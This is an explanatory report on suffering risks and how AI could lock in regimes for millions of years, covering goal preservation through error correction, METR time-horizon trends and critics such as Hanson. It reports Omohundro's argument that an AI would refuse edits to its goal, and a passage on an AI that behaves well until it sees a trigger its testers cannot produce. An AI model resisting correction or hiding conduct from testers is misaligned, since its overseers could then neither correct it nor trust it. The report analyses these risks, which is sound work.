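# When AI could make large-scale suffering irreversible: forecasts of autonomy, self-perpetuation and space expansion, and what they imply for prevention

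## What it means for suffering to be locked in

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of suffering on a scale that is large compared with all suffering expected in the future. The term is used in longtermism, a school of moral philosophy concerned with how present choices affect the very distant future. Writers on s-risks pay particular attention to suffering that nobody could later stop, because it might continue for thousands or millions of years.

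Every large and cruel institution of the past relied on human workers, soldiers and officials, who can change their minds, disobey, and die. AI-run machines able to do all of their work could in principle keep such an institution running against the wishes of everyone else. When this might become possible is a technical question, separate from whether anyone would want it.

### Suffering risks and how they could arise

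The usual definition of s-risks dates from 2016, when David Althaus and Lukas Gloor wrote of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts" (quoted in DiGiovanni, *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*). Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, requires the suffering to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude. Comparing suffering with today's level can give a different result from comparing it with expected future suffering, which is the measure used from here on. A thousandfold rise would far exceed all other expected suffering if humanity stays on Earth, but it might be a small share of the total if humanity settles many planets.

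Baumann sorts s-risks by their cause. An *incidental* s-risk arises when the most efficient way for an agent to reach its goal creates a great deal of suffering as a by-product. DiGiovanni's example is a civilisation that forces enormous numbers of digital minds to do its computing, as slaveholders forced people to work while giving their suffering no moral weight. The owners might prefer workers that feel no pain but still be unwilling to pay for them.

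An *agential* s-risk arises when someone intends the harm. A dictator with advanced technology could punish enemies without end, out of sadism or a belief that they deserve it. The motive can also be purely strategic, as when two AI systems in conflict threaten each other with terrible outcomes and one of them carries out the threat.

In a *natural* s-risk, no powerful agent causes the suffering. Baumann's example is wildlife on many planets facing the same hunger, disease and predation as wild animals on Earth. He considers this kind the least worrying, since there is no sign of life beyond Earth. If people brought wildlife to other planets, he would class the resulting suffering as an incidental s-risk.

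Baumann describes his examples as informed guesses and thinks that together they might account for only a small fraction of s-risks. Suffering on the scale the field describes has no precedent, and Knutsson (2025) calls the risks he analyzes "purported" in the title of *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*. He also points out that measures against one of these risks may increase another, so preventing human extinction can conflict with preventing s-risks.

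### Lock-in and persistent states

A lock-in is a state of affairs that, once entered, will very probably last for a very long time, whatever later people want. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill formalize the underlying idea in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). Let *S* be the set of all detailed states the world could be in at a single moment, so that history is a path through *S*. A *persistent state* is a subset *A* of *S* such that, if the world is in *A*, the expected time it stays there is extremely long. Human extinction is their clearest example. The continued existence of humanity is another, so a great deal can change while the world remains in a persistent state.

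The definition is hard to meet. An arrangement with a constant 1% chance of collapse each year lasts a century on average, but has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an annual chance of collapse below about seven in ten million, which no government has come close to achieving.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill prefers the definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can). Under this definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time and far less uncertain afterwards. Defining lock-in as a state that nobody is able to leave would exclude what MacAskill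 regards as a central case, in which rulers could change course at any time but never do. He accepts that his preferred definition draws no sharp line between lock-in and other lasting effects of past choices.

That definition is broader than this report needs. It covers, for example, a contest between two great powers that might settle the character of the distant future even if the winner's institutions kept changing. The narrower concern for s-risks is that a particular arrangement that produces suffering will keep producing it.

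Some uses of "lock-in" are too loose for this report. *What is lock-in*, by Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in, lists the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mussolini as past lock-ins achieved without AI. But the Allies destroyed Hitler's and Mussolini's regimes within a generation, and Stalin's successors dismantled much of his terror soon after he died. These were failed attempts at lock-in, and the reasons they failed matter below.

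### Feasibility, attempt and content

Discussions of lock-in often run three questions together. One is when a lock-in becomes *feasible*, meaning that some actor could technically bring it about. Another is how likely anyone is to attempt it, or to bring it about by accident. The last is whether the thing locked in would contain great suffering. For any given period the probabilities multiply:

P(locked-in suffering) = P(feasible) × P(brought about, if feasible) × P(great suffering, if locked in)

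Multiplying invented probabilities of 80%, 25% and 5% gives 1%. Someone could therefore be nearly certain that lock-in will become feasible this century and still think locked-in suffering is unlikely.

*Feasibility* has the most technical literature, though that literature is thinner than its sometimes confident tone suggests. Holden Karnofsky argued in a widely read series that this may be the most important century in history, partly because AI could make societies stable for billions of years. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called the claim about stability one of the weakest in his case and described his own treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". The longer analysis by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman came later.

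MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that some people will try to make their values permanent once the means exist, because rulers of many kinds have tried before and power is useful for promoting almost any values. For example, between 1209 and 1229 Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. It is less clear from history that such attempts succeed. MacAskill's own examples include Mary I of England, who burned Protestants, and Elizabeth I, who was executing Catholics a few years later. Overall, he thinks events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could turn out to be. He offers that figure as a personal view and does not derive it from a model.

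Lock-in can happen without anyone attempting it. Formation Research distinguishes deliberate from accidental lock-in, and a competitive economy could end up in a permanent arrangement that no participant chose.

The evidence is weakest on *content*. A lock-in can be benign. MacAskill imagines AI enforcing institutions based on the liberal values of the United States Constitution, which many people would welcome. But he also argues that people who seize absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and so more likely to produce extremely bad outcomes. DiGiovanni gives two general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable: there is no direct evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have goals other than causing suffering. The second reason applies much less to incidental s-risks, which require only indifference to suffering.

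### Factory farming: entrenched but reversible

Factory farming is the closest existing thing to an incidental s-risk, and it helps to show what lock-in would add. According to DiGiovanni, people have killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat every year since 1970, rising to about 70 billion by 2020. Baumann (2017) argues that technological capacity and indifference were enough to produce this system without malice. People wanted cheap food and technology made it possible to supply it, though most buyers do not approve of animal suffering as such.

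Factory farming is plainly entrenched. Companies have sunk money into buildings and supply chains, and consumers have settled habits. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental effects, distinguishes path dependency, in which past decisions make some future choices more expensive than others, from lock-in, in which past decisions put the alternatives out of reach. Factory farming is a case of path dependency, because ending it would be expensive and politically difficult but still possible.

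Ending factory farming remains possible because it depends on people at every stage. Workers have to staff the barns and slaughterhouses, customers have to buy the meat, and legislatures have to keep the practice legal. If enough people in any of these positions changed their minds, the system would shrink or stop. Slavery was profitable, legally protected and centuries old, but governments abolished it. Technology may weaken factory farming too, since Baumann and DiGiovanni expect that meat grown from cells could displace conventional animal products.

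Baumann does not count factory farming as an s-risk because its scale is too small, but a practice that is too small to qualify in any one year might become an s-risk if it never ended. At the 2020 rate of 7 × 10<sup>10</sup> land animals a year, factory farming would kill 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> in a million years. Whether that total qualified would depend on how much other suffering occurred in the same period.

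### The conditions for lock-in

Suppose nearly everyone came to want factory farming abolished. It could then continue only if something counteracted each of the ways people can now end it.

| Condition | Where factory farming is exposed today | Which lock-ins need it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals that do not drift | Buyers and voters change their views, and new generations replace old ones | Every lock-in that depends on agents continuing to run it |
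| Agents that act without people | Workers can strike or leave | Every lock-in that has to survive human refusal to work |
| Enforcement against opponents | Legislatures can ban the practice and send inspectors | Only those with opponents able to end them |
| Hardware that machines maintain and replace | Barns, trucks and feed mills wear out, and people repair them | Every machine-run lock-in that has to outlast its first equipment |
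| Distance from outside intervention | Farms lie within reach of governments and neighbours | Only those that outsiders would otherwise stop |

The first, second and fourth rows are the core requirements. An arrangement that is to last without human labour or consent needs machines to run it, machines to rebuild those machines, and goals that stay the same throughout. Whether goals can be preserved for that long depends on error correction and copying. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a regime can hardly ensure that its human supporters never waver, but that permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure from AI supporters.

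Some lock-ins could last without enforcement. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose categories Formation Research summarises, distinguishes three kinds of dystopia. A small group imposes an *enforced* dystopia on everyone else, the inhabitants of a *desired* dystopia want it because they are misguided, and the inhabitants of an *undesired* dystopia dislike it but cannot coordinate to change it. Only the enforced kind needs a police force to control the majority. MacAskill suggests that a future dictator could design a population, digital or biological, to endorse the regime, which would make surveillance largely unnecessary. The victims of an incidental s-risk might also be unable to resist, as farmed animals are today.

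Either enforcement or distance can protect an arrangement from being overturned. A world government would have no outside rivals, so it could lock in an arrangement without leaving Earth. A small group that could not defeat its rivals might get the same security by moving somewhere in space where they could not follow. Space also has far more energy and material than Earth, which could allow suffering on a larger scale.

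Wildlife on a distant planet differs from the other cases because, once organisms are reproducing there, their suffering needs no agent to hold a goal, repair a machine or suppress an opponent. It continues for as long as the planet stays habitable and nobody intervenes, whether because nobody can reach it or nobody cares to. People would still need technology to put the organisms there.

### Whether digital minds can suffer

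Many of the largest s-risks assume that software can have experiences, and nobody knows whether it can. Greaves and MacAskill write that the leading theories in philosophy of mind support the idea that consciousness is not essentially biological. Baumann says that most experts accept digital sentience as possible in theory, though it is by no means certain, while DiGiovanni calls the capacity of digital minds to suffer philosophically controversial. These positions are compatible, because digital sentience could be possible in principle without any particular machine being sentient. Baumann adds that no reliable test for sentience exists, especially for systems very unlike human brains. People might therefore cause suffering in machines without noticing, or put great effort into protecting machines that feel nothing.

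Even if digital minds can suffer, their makers might find it easy to build useful ones that do not. DiGiovanni regards this as an open question. It matters because an owner indifferent to suffering would have no reason to build minds that suffer if painless ones cost nothing extra.

Whether digital lives are possible affects the potential scale of s-risks more than it affects whether s-risks exist. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* estimates that a civilisation across the Milky Way could contain about 10<sup>36</sup> biological lives, or 10<sup>45</sup> lives if digital ones are possible. For a civilisation that never leaves Earth, the estimates are 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup>. These are rough figures and count all lives, including happy ones. Without digital lives, the Milky Way figure is a billion times smaller but still vastly larger than today's population.

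Several s-risks could occur whether or not machines can feel anything. A permanent tyranny could torment human beings, and settlers could take animal farming or wildlife to other worlds, with AI supplying the labour, enforcement or transport. The conditions in the table don't depend on machines having feelings either, because they concern what machines can do.

### What an AI timeline is

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as a median date or as probabilities for several dates. To interpret one, a reader needs to know how the forecaster defined that ability and when they made the forecast. DiGiovanni cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers whose median forecast was that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2059. In August 2025, MacAskill quoted Metaculus, a public forecasting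 site, as giving a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100, on one definition. These forecasts came from different people, three years apart, and concerned different achievements, so the gap between them does not measure a change of opinion.

The milestone used here is *fully automated AI R&D*, the point at which AI systems do all the research and engineering that produces better AI, without needing humans. It matters because AI progress would then no longer depend on the number or speed of human researchers, and later technologies might follow in quick succession. *Short timelines* means that this happens before about 2030, and *long timelines* means after about 2035, with dates in between counted as neither. Some authors use different cut-offs, which are given with their forecasts.

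Lock-in may not come early even if AI timelines are short, because software that can design its successor may still rely on people to run power stations, make chips and obey orders. Each condition in the table therefore needs its own date. The point of no return could also come before lock-in, if a group that holds power only briefly uses that time to secure more, so a late date for lock-in does not guarantee a long period in which to prevent it.

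## How a goal could be preserved for millions of years

The first condition for lock-in is a goal that does not drift. Later generations have changed laws, faiths and party programmes, even where the founders tried hard to prevent it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the most detailed case that machines could preserve goals better. It claims that, once AGI exists, people could store a detailed specification of almost any set of values without losing information, and could build institutions out of AGI systems that would pursue those values until something outside stopped them. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

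The AGI in this argument can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but it need not be more intelligent than people. Finnveden and colleagues make claims about what is feasible and say little about what is likely. They accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution that its founders could never change, and that most people might come to similar moral views after enough reflection. Extreme stability might also come about by default, without great effort, in a world with no major technologies left to invent, no human ageing, and AI that people could cheaply give any goal.

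### Why past regimes ended

When rulers die, power passes to people with other ideas. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, regards succession as by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They contrast this with an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, since Sandberg estimates how long dictators hold office, while Caplan describes what happens to their doctrine after they leave. Still, such a small gain suggests that an immortal dictator with an otherwise ordinary regime would soon lose power for some other reason.

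Sometimes a foreign army ends a regime. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without fighting it. Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but its government took them up again after an American fleet visited in 1853.

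Other regimes fall to rebels at home, often because soldiers and police join the revolt or stand aside. New technology can change values too. Farming brought people into larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread.

AGI could in principle remove each of these causes. Software does not age, machines could replace soldiers who might mutiny, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. A civilisation that had already invented every major technology would not be disrupted by new ones. Finnveden and colleagues offer the list as a reason not to treat past instability as strong evidence about the future. An institution that escaped every past cause of collapse might still collapse for a new reason, so the list does not show that such an institution would last.

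### Storing a goal in detail

Writing preserves far less than a mind contains. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about moral dilemmas created by later technology, because they did not record enough of their views. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds. If scientists learn to emulate a human brain in software, an institution could store emulations of its founders and consult them. Otherwise, it could store an AGI system that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders and learning how they wanted their rules applied.

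In the Forethought essay, MacAskill describes a scenario in which a dominant power trains an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, stores copies of the AGI in several places, and gives it authority over the military and police machines. As those machines learn and change, the original AGI is reloaded from storage to check that they still follow the constitution. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution, in place of the Supreme Court.

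### The arithmetic of error correction

Stored data decays, as stray particles and ageing parts flip a bit here and there. The basic remedy is to keep several copies. Suppose an institution compares its copies once a year and overwrites any that disagree with the majority. Suppose also that each copy has a 1% chance of corruption between checks, independently of the others. With three copies, the record is lost if at least two go wrong in the same year:

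3 × 0.01<sup>2</sup> × 0.99 + 0.01<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.0003

That is about 3 in 10,000. With eleven copies, at least six must go wrong together. There are 462 ways to choose six copies from eleven, so the chance is close to 462 × 0.01<sup>6</sup> × 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 4 in 10 billion. Each added pair of copies makes failure many times less likely.

| Copies | Chance of losing the record in one year | Chance of losing it within a million years | The same, with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a shared failure |
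|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 in 10,000 | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 11 | 4 in 10 billion | About 0.04% | About 63% |
| 21 | 3 in 100 million billion | About 3 in 100 billion | About 63% |

The calculation is pessimistic in treating any majority of damaged copies as a loss, since damaged copies of a long record would rarely be damaged in the same way. Error-correcting codes can also protect data with much less extra storage than full copies need.

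Machines also make errors while computing, and the same approach works for these. A system can run each step on several pieces of hardware and pass on the most common answer. For a computation of *w* operations, the total work, including repeats, grows in proportion to *w* log *w*. Going from a trillion operations to a trillion trillion doubles the logarithm, so each operation needs about twice as much repetition. Ordinary hardware is already reliable enough that engineers seldom do this except in especially important applications.

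All these results assume that errors are independent. The last column of the table adds an event that has a one-in-a-million chance each year of corrupting most of the copies at once. Going from 11 copies to 21 then makes almost no difference to the risk, because nearly all of it comes from that event.

Finnveden and colleagues recognise that even cleverly encoded data would be lost if, for example, a meteor hit the computer and destroyed every bit in it. They propose spreading copies across the Earth and eventually across space, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

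Keeping sites far apart protects against meteors and earthquakes, but much less against a flaw in software that every site runs or an attacker who can reach every site through a network. When it comes to hostile outsiders, Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since a hack might do worldwide damage in a highly centralised world but would not in a decentralised one. An institution could run differently designed systems at different sites, but it would then have to ensure that they all interpreted its goal the same way.

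In a post on digital error correction, Formation Research agrees that values could survive intact in this way, and says nobody has worked on the idea explicitly since *AGI and Lock-in*. It suggests weakening such a lock-in by adding random errors to the controlling system or giving the system a built-in expiry date, but notes that an AI able to modify its own design could defeat a built-in restart.

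### Why an agent would protect its goal

Accurate storage would achieve little if the systems in charge were willing to change the goal themselves. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that most goal-directed systems would have a reason to keep their goals. For example, a system whose only goal is to keep a factory running would refuse an edit that gave it a different goal, because it would judge the edit by its current goal and predict that the factory would run less well afterwards. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, cruel or kind, because a goal is usually less likely to be achieved once an agent stops pursuing it.

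MacAskill argues that people have a similar reason to hold on to power, because giving it up risks a takeover by people with opposite values. He expects that future technology will let people edit their own beliefs and preferences, and that some would use it to make themselves permanently certain of a religion or loyal to a party. People can also choose a preference, such as wanting to obey a teacher, and protect it by choosing to want to keep it.

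However, a goal can allow for its own revision in response to particular things, such as a vote or further moral reflection, and Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to be stable against everything else. An agent may also be unable to preserve its values despite having a reason to, as happens with people. It can refuse an edit that it sees coming, but if its values shift a little with each new experience, there may never be a distinct change for it to refuse.

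### Learning can change what a system wants

Error correction guarantees that a machine stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but it does not prevent changes that result from correct processing. An AI system that manages anything in the real world has to learn new facts and adjust its methods, and this learning might alter its goals.

How easily new experience could change an AGI's values depends on how the system holds them. If they sit in a separate component, like a file that the rest of the system consults, an institution could protect the file and let everything else learn freely. Human values seem instead to be spread across habits, intuitions and patterns of thought that experience keeps changing. If AGI is similar, Finnveden and colleagues say, it is hard to be confident that new experience would never shift its values. Robin Hanson, an economist and longstanding critic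 of these arguments, thinks there are good reasons to doubt that AGI will have separable values at all, as he writes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 reply on the blog Overcoming Bias to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*.

Finnveden and colleagues wrote most of their proposals for the harder case. An institution could copy the whole mind, including its values, and restore it to its original state any number of times. It could reset systems doing routine work before they had time to drift. Systems that needed long experience could work under supervisors with less experience. For an important decision, the institution could start many fresh copies, brief each one differently, and have them debate and vote.

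Voting among copies removes random drift because a majority is unlikely to drift the same way by chance, and this is less likely with eleven copies than with three. Voting doesn't protect against an argument or experience that pushes every copy the same way, and minds copied from one original are especially likely to share weaknesses. Giving the copies different briefings reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

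Testing has a similar gap, because a system that had turned against the institution could behave well until it saw a signal its testers couldn't produce. One such signal is the prime factors of an enormous number, which anyone can check by multiplication but which may be impractical to find. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system whenever it meets such an input and using tools that read its internal reasoning. They think it more likely than not that a determined institution could eventually build AGI transparent enough for this, though they are significantly uncertain about how readable future systems will be.

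These safeguards could themselves cause suffering. Testers might run thousands of copies of a mind through highly stressful situations to learn how it behaves. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems could matter morally and that such an institution might therefore be a moral catastrophe. They think it might be possible to design systems that the process would not harm.

### A perfect copy still has to interpret its goal

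Suppose a regime instructs its machines to keep supplying the population with meat from farmed animals, and centuries later someone invents an identical product grown from cells. The original instruction survives intact, but it does not settle whether the founders cared about using animals or only about the meat. Two fresh copies of the founding AGI, briefed differently, might disagree about whether to close the farms, so whether the suffering continued would depend on how somebody had summarised the situation.

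Finnveden and colleagues propose signs that an AI system has misinterpreted its original values rather than responded reasonably to new facts. A new judgment might plainly contradict those values. A less-informed version of the system, given a fair summary of the new view, might be confident that it broke a rule the system never wanted broken. Or the judgment might depend on the order in which copies of the system heard the arguments, even though the copies themselves think the order should make no difference.

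If the copies still could not agree, a cautious institution could pick an option that was safe but not ideal, and keep its systems away from the question in future. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy, and then technology, to prevent unfamiliar dilemmas. A regime could therefore keep an incoherent set of values indefinitely by preventing anyone from examining them.

If there are moral truths that careful reasoners eventually discover, institutions that allowed philosophical inquiry might all end up behaving alike, whatever their founders wanted. Finnveden and colleagues concede that their claim about preserving many different value systems would then fail for these institutions, though it would still hold for those that refused to investigate. This is only partly reassuring for someone worried about locked-in cruelty, because the institutions most likely to refuse may be those whose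 values would change most if they investigated.

### Whether everything complex decays

Hanson objects more broadly that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not die either, but he says it "consistently rots". In an essay on decay at Overcoming Bias, he distinguishes simple modular things, such as cars, from complex systems that adapt. An owner willing to pay can keep a car almost as good as new by replacing its parts. Firms, legal systems and large programs lose flexibility as they adapt, and he thinks nobody knows how to prevent this at a reasonable cost. He expects that people who imagine an eternal mind preserving its values have not accounted for this decay.

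Programmers disagree about the software example. Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, says old programs fail because they aren't maintained to keep up with the newer systems around them. A programmer quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Software Rot?* uses a Java interface dating from 1998 or earlier and finds that repeated updates have made it more flexible. Hanson himself accepts generalist species as one clear exception in nature, because they have kept their ability to adapt over immense periods even though the individual animals age and die. He suspects that this has required large and continual sacrifices over the course of evolution.

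The owners of a mind stored as a file can restore it exactly to an earlier state, which no one can do with a firm or a legal system. But the restored mind would know nothing of what had happened since that state was saved. If its surroundings had changed, it would have to adapt again, and both decay and drift begin with adaptation. An institution that controlled its surroundings could avoid this by keeping them the same, but one with rivals would have to adapt to keep up with them.

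### Rivals and outside shocks

Karnofsky takes a similar view in the Cold Takes post where he calls lock-in a weak point in his own argument. He thinks technology could greatly reduce most of the forces that change societies, including ageing, generational turnover, natural events, and governments' limited ability to monitor what goes on. He is much less sure that it would end competition between societies, because a government with complete control at home could still be attacked from outside. Hanson had criticised him on this point in a blog post.

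Karnofsky sees several ways military competition might end anyway. The first group to automate science could, within months, gain a lead equivalent to several centuries of progress. The major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. If competition continued, its outcome might still be predictable, with the hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings populating most of the galaxy.

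Hanson complains that MacAskill's book conflates these two routes. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and imposes fixed values. In the other, competition gradually selects the values that spread best. Hanson doubts the takeover route because he thinks the only scenario that comes close to making it possible is a single AI rapidly outgrowing all of humanity, which he considers unlikely.

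*AGI and Lock-in* does not rely on that scenario, since it assumes that most of the world's powers agree to set up the institution. MacAskill's later essay also describes routes without a single ruler. For example, two countries could sign a treaty and build its terms into all their military and police machines, provided each could verify the other's systems. This would be the kind of alternative mechanism Hanson asks for, but rivals have rarely managed the level of cooperation and verification it requires.

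Hanson also warns that attempts to prevent lock-in could cause it. In his book, MacAskill favours limits on competition between nations and a long period of moral deliberation before any irreversible decision. Hanson thinks a central power strong enough to enforce this would itself be dangerous, and that values would converge faster under it than under free competition.

Natural disasters are easier to assess. Finnveden and colleagues use Toby Ord's estimate that the existential risk from them is about 1 in 10,000 this century. At a constant rate, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one such catastrophe in a million years, so an institution as fragile as humanity probably would not last that long. Finnveden and colleagues expect machines to do much better. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten humanity mainly by blocking sunlight and killing plants, but machines could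 run on nuclear power or stored energy. Biological diseases would not affect them.

Alien civilisations are the main reason a goal might not be preserved permanently. Hanson expects that any power dominating Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so he does not think it could dominate forever. Finnveden and colleagues also expect billions of years to pass before any contact with aliens, which they consider the most likely cause of disruption to an otherwise stable society. On either timeline, aliens would probably arrive too late to prevent suffering that lasts a hundred million years.

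### How confident the proponents are

Finnveden and colleagues regard their arguments about storing values and preventing disruption as solid. They are less certain that AGI systems would remain faithful, because they have no argument that identifies and rules out every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that lasts millions of years on Earth, since it could stagnate completely and so avoid most of the learning that might change its values. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and argue that the probability should be put at 20% or higher.

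Karnofsky is "far from confident" in his own reasoning. He also thinks most of his case that this century is important would hold even without lock-in, because the transition to a world run by something other than humans would happen only once.

Other critics question the historical argument. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls it contentious to claim, as MacAskill does, that society is unusually malleable now and that history tends to run from early flexibility to later rigidity. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, points out that culture changes human values quickly even without AI. He doubts that all influence over AI must come early and then vanish, since people might have a long time to respond to its behaviour and reward what they liked. These objections don't refute the technical argument, which rests on what new machines could do.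 They bear more on how soon the chance to prevent a lock-in would disappear.

### Why this condition comes after AGI

People can already keep redundant copies of a file, but they cannot yet build AI systems that competently pursue a complicated goal for decades, or reliably tell whether such a system's goals have changed. Finnveden and colleagues therefore do not claim that stable institutions would be feasible as soon as AGI arrives. Even a well-funded group that wanted the stabilising features could need more time after that to develop them.

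The lag might be short. AGI could speed up the necessary research, and someone seeking lock-in would have an easier task than a company selling AI. A dominant institution could ban competing systems, so it could use slow, expensive ones that it understood well. It would need only human-level AI, with values similar but not necessarily identical to the founders'.

Their definition of AGI is also demanding. It includes physical work, so AI systems could fully automate AI R&D without meeting it. Finnveden and colleagues think that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough for extreme stability, which would make such stability possible sooner.

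An institution could also build up to million-year stability gradually. MacAskill describes a government that can hold power for 10 years, uses them to secure another 20, and uses those to secure 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be achievable. Seventeen such periods would cover more than a million years. If the government had a 90% chance of surviving each period, its chance of surviving them all would be about 17%. If it instead halved the risk of failure each time, starting from 10%, its chance would be about 81%. In that second case, most of the risk would fall in the early periods, so opponents would have their best chance of stopping the government decades before any institution was able to last a million years.

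## When AI agents could run long projects without people

Even a regime with a perfectly preserved goal would depend on people if its machines needed a human to correct them every few minutes. The best-known measure of how much AI systems can do unaided is the *time horizon*, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Many forecasters extend its trend to estimate when AI could do months or years of work alone, although METR warns that a time horizon is not how long an agent can act on its own.

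### How METR computes a time horizon

METR pays specialists in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. AI agents, which are models connected to tools and able to work in many steps, then attempt each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic curve that gives the chance of success at each length. With length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

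P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is *h*. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at at least 16 hours. The 80% horizon is about 4 hours, according to the writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, these two values would make *b* equal to 1. The model would then complete 94% of one-hour tasks, half of 16-hour tasks and about 9% of tasks that take a person a working month.

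The agent usually works several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. Its success also varies widely among tasks of the same length. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend and its rival doubling times

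METR's estimates rise from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, puts OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview the following month. The measured growth rate depends on the starting year.

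| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times | METR, January 2026 |
| 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 6.9 times | METR, January 2026 |
| 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 17 times | METR, January 2026 |

For the January estimates, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number taking eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In March, METR (2026) reported a correction to its statistical method that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less, so the January doubling times are slightly too short. Later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used 4 to 4.5 months in April 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute calculated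 4.2 months for the 80% horizon in May.

Some of the apparent speed-up since 2024 may come from how METR measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this easier range mainly in 2024, which would make growth since then look unusually fast.

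The trend is more robust to uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger testers tended to attempt the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

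METR labels any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Its original tasks ran from one second to 16 hours, and even the enlarged set has few long ones. When a model succeeds at most of them, there are too few failures to show at what task length its success rate falls below 50%, so the estimate depends heavily on the statistical method. The "16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound.

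*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 update, which had longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

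### From a day's work to a year's

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. From 16 hours, it takes log<sub>2</sub>(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings to reach a month and log<sub>2</sub>(2,000/16) ≈ 7.0 to reach a year. The dates below count from March 2026, and the 80% rows start from 4 hours.

| Task length and success rate | Doublings | If horizons double every 4 months | If they double every 7 months |
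|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% | 3.4 | 14 months (May 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |
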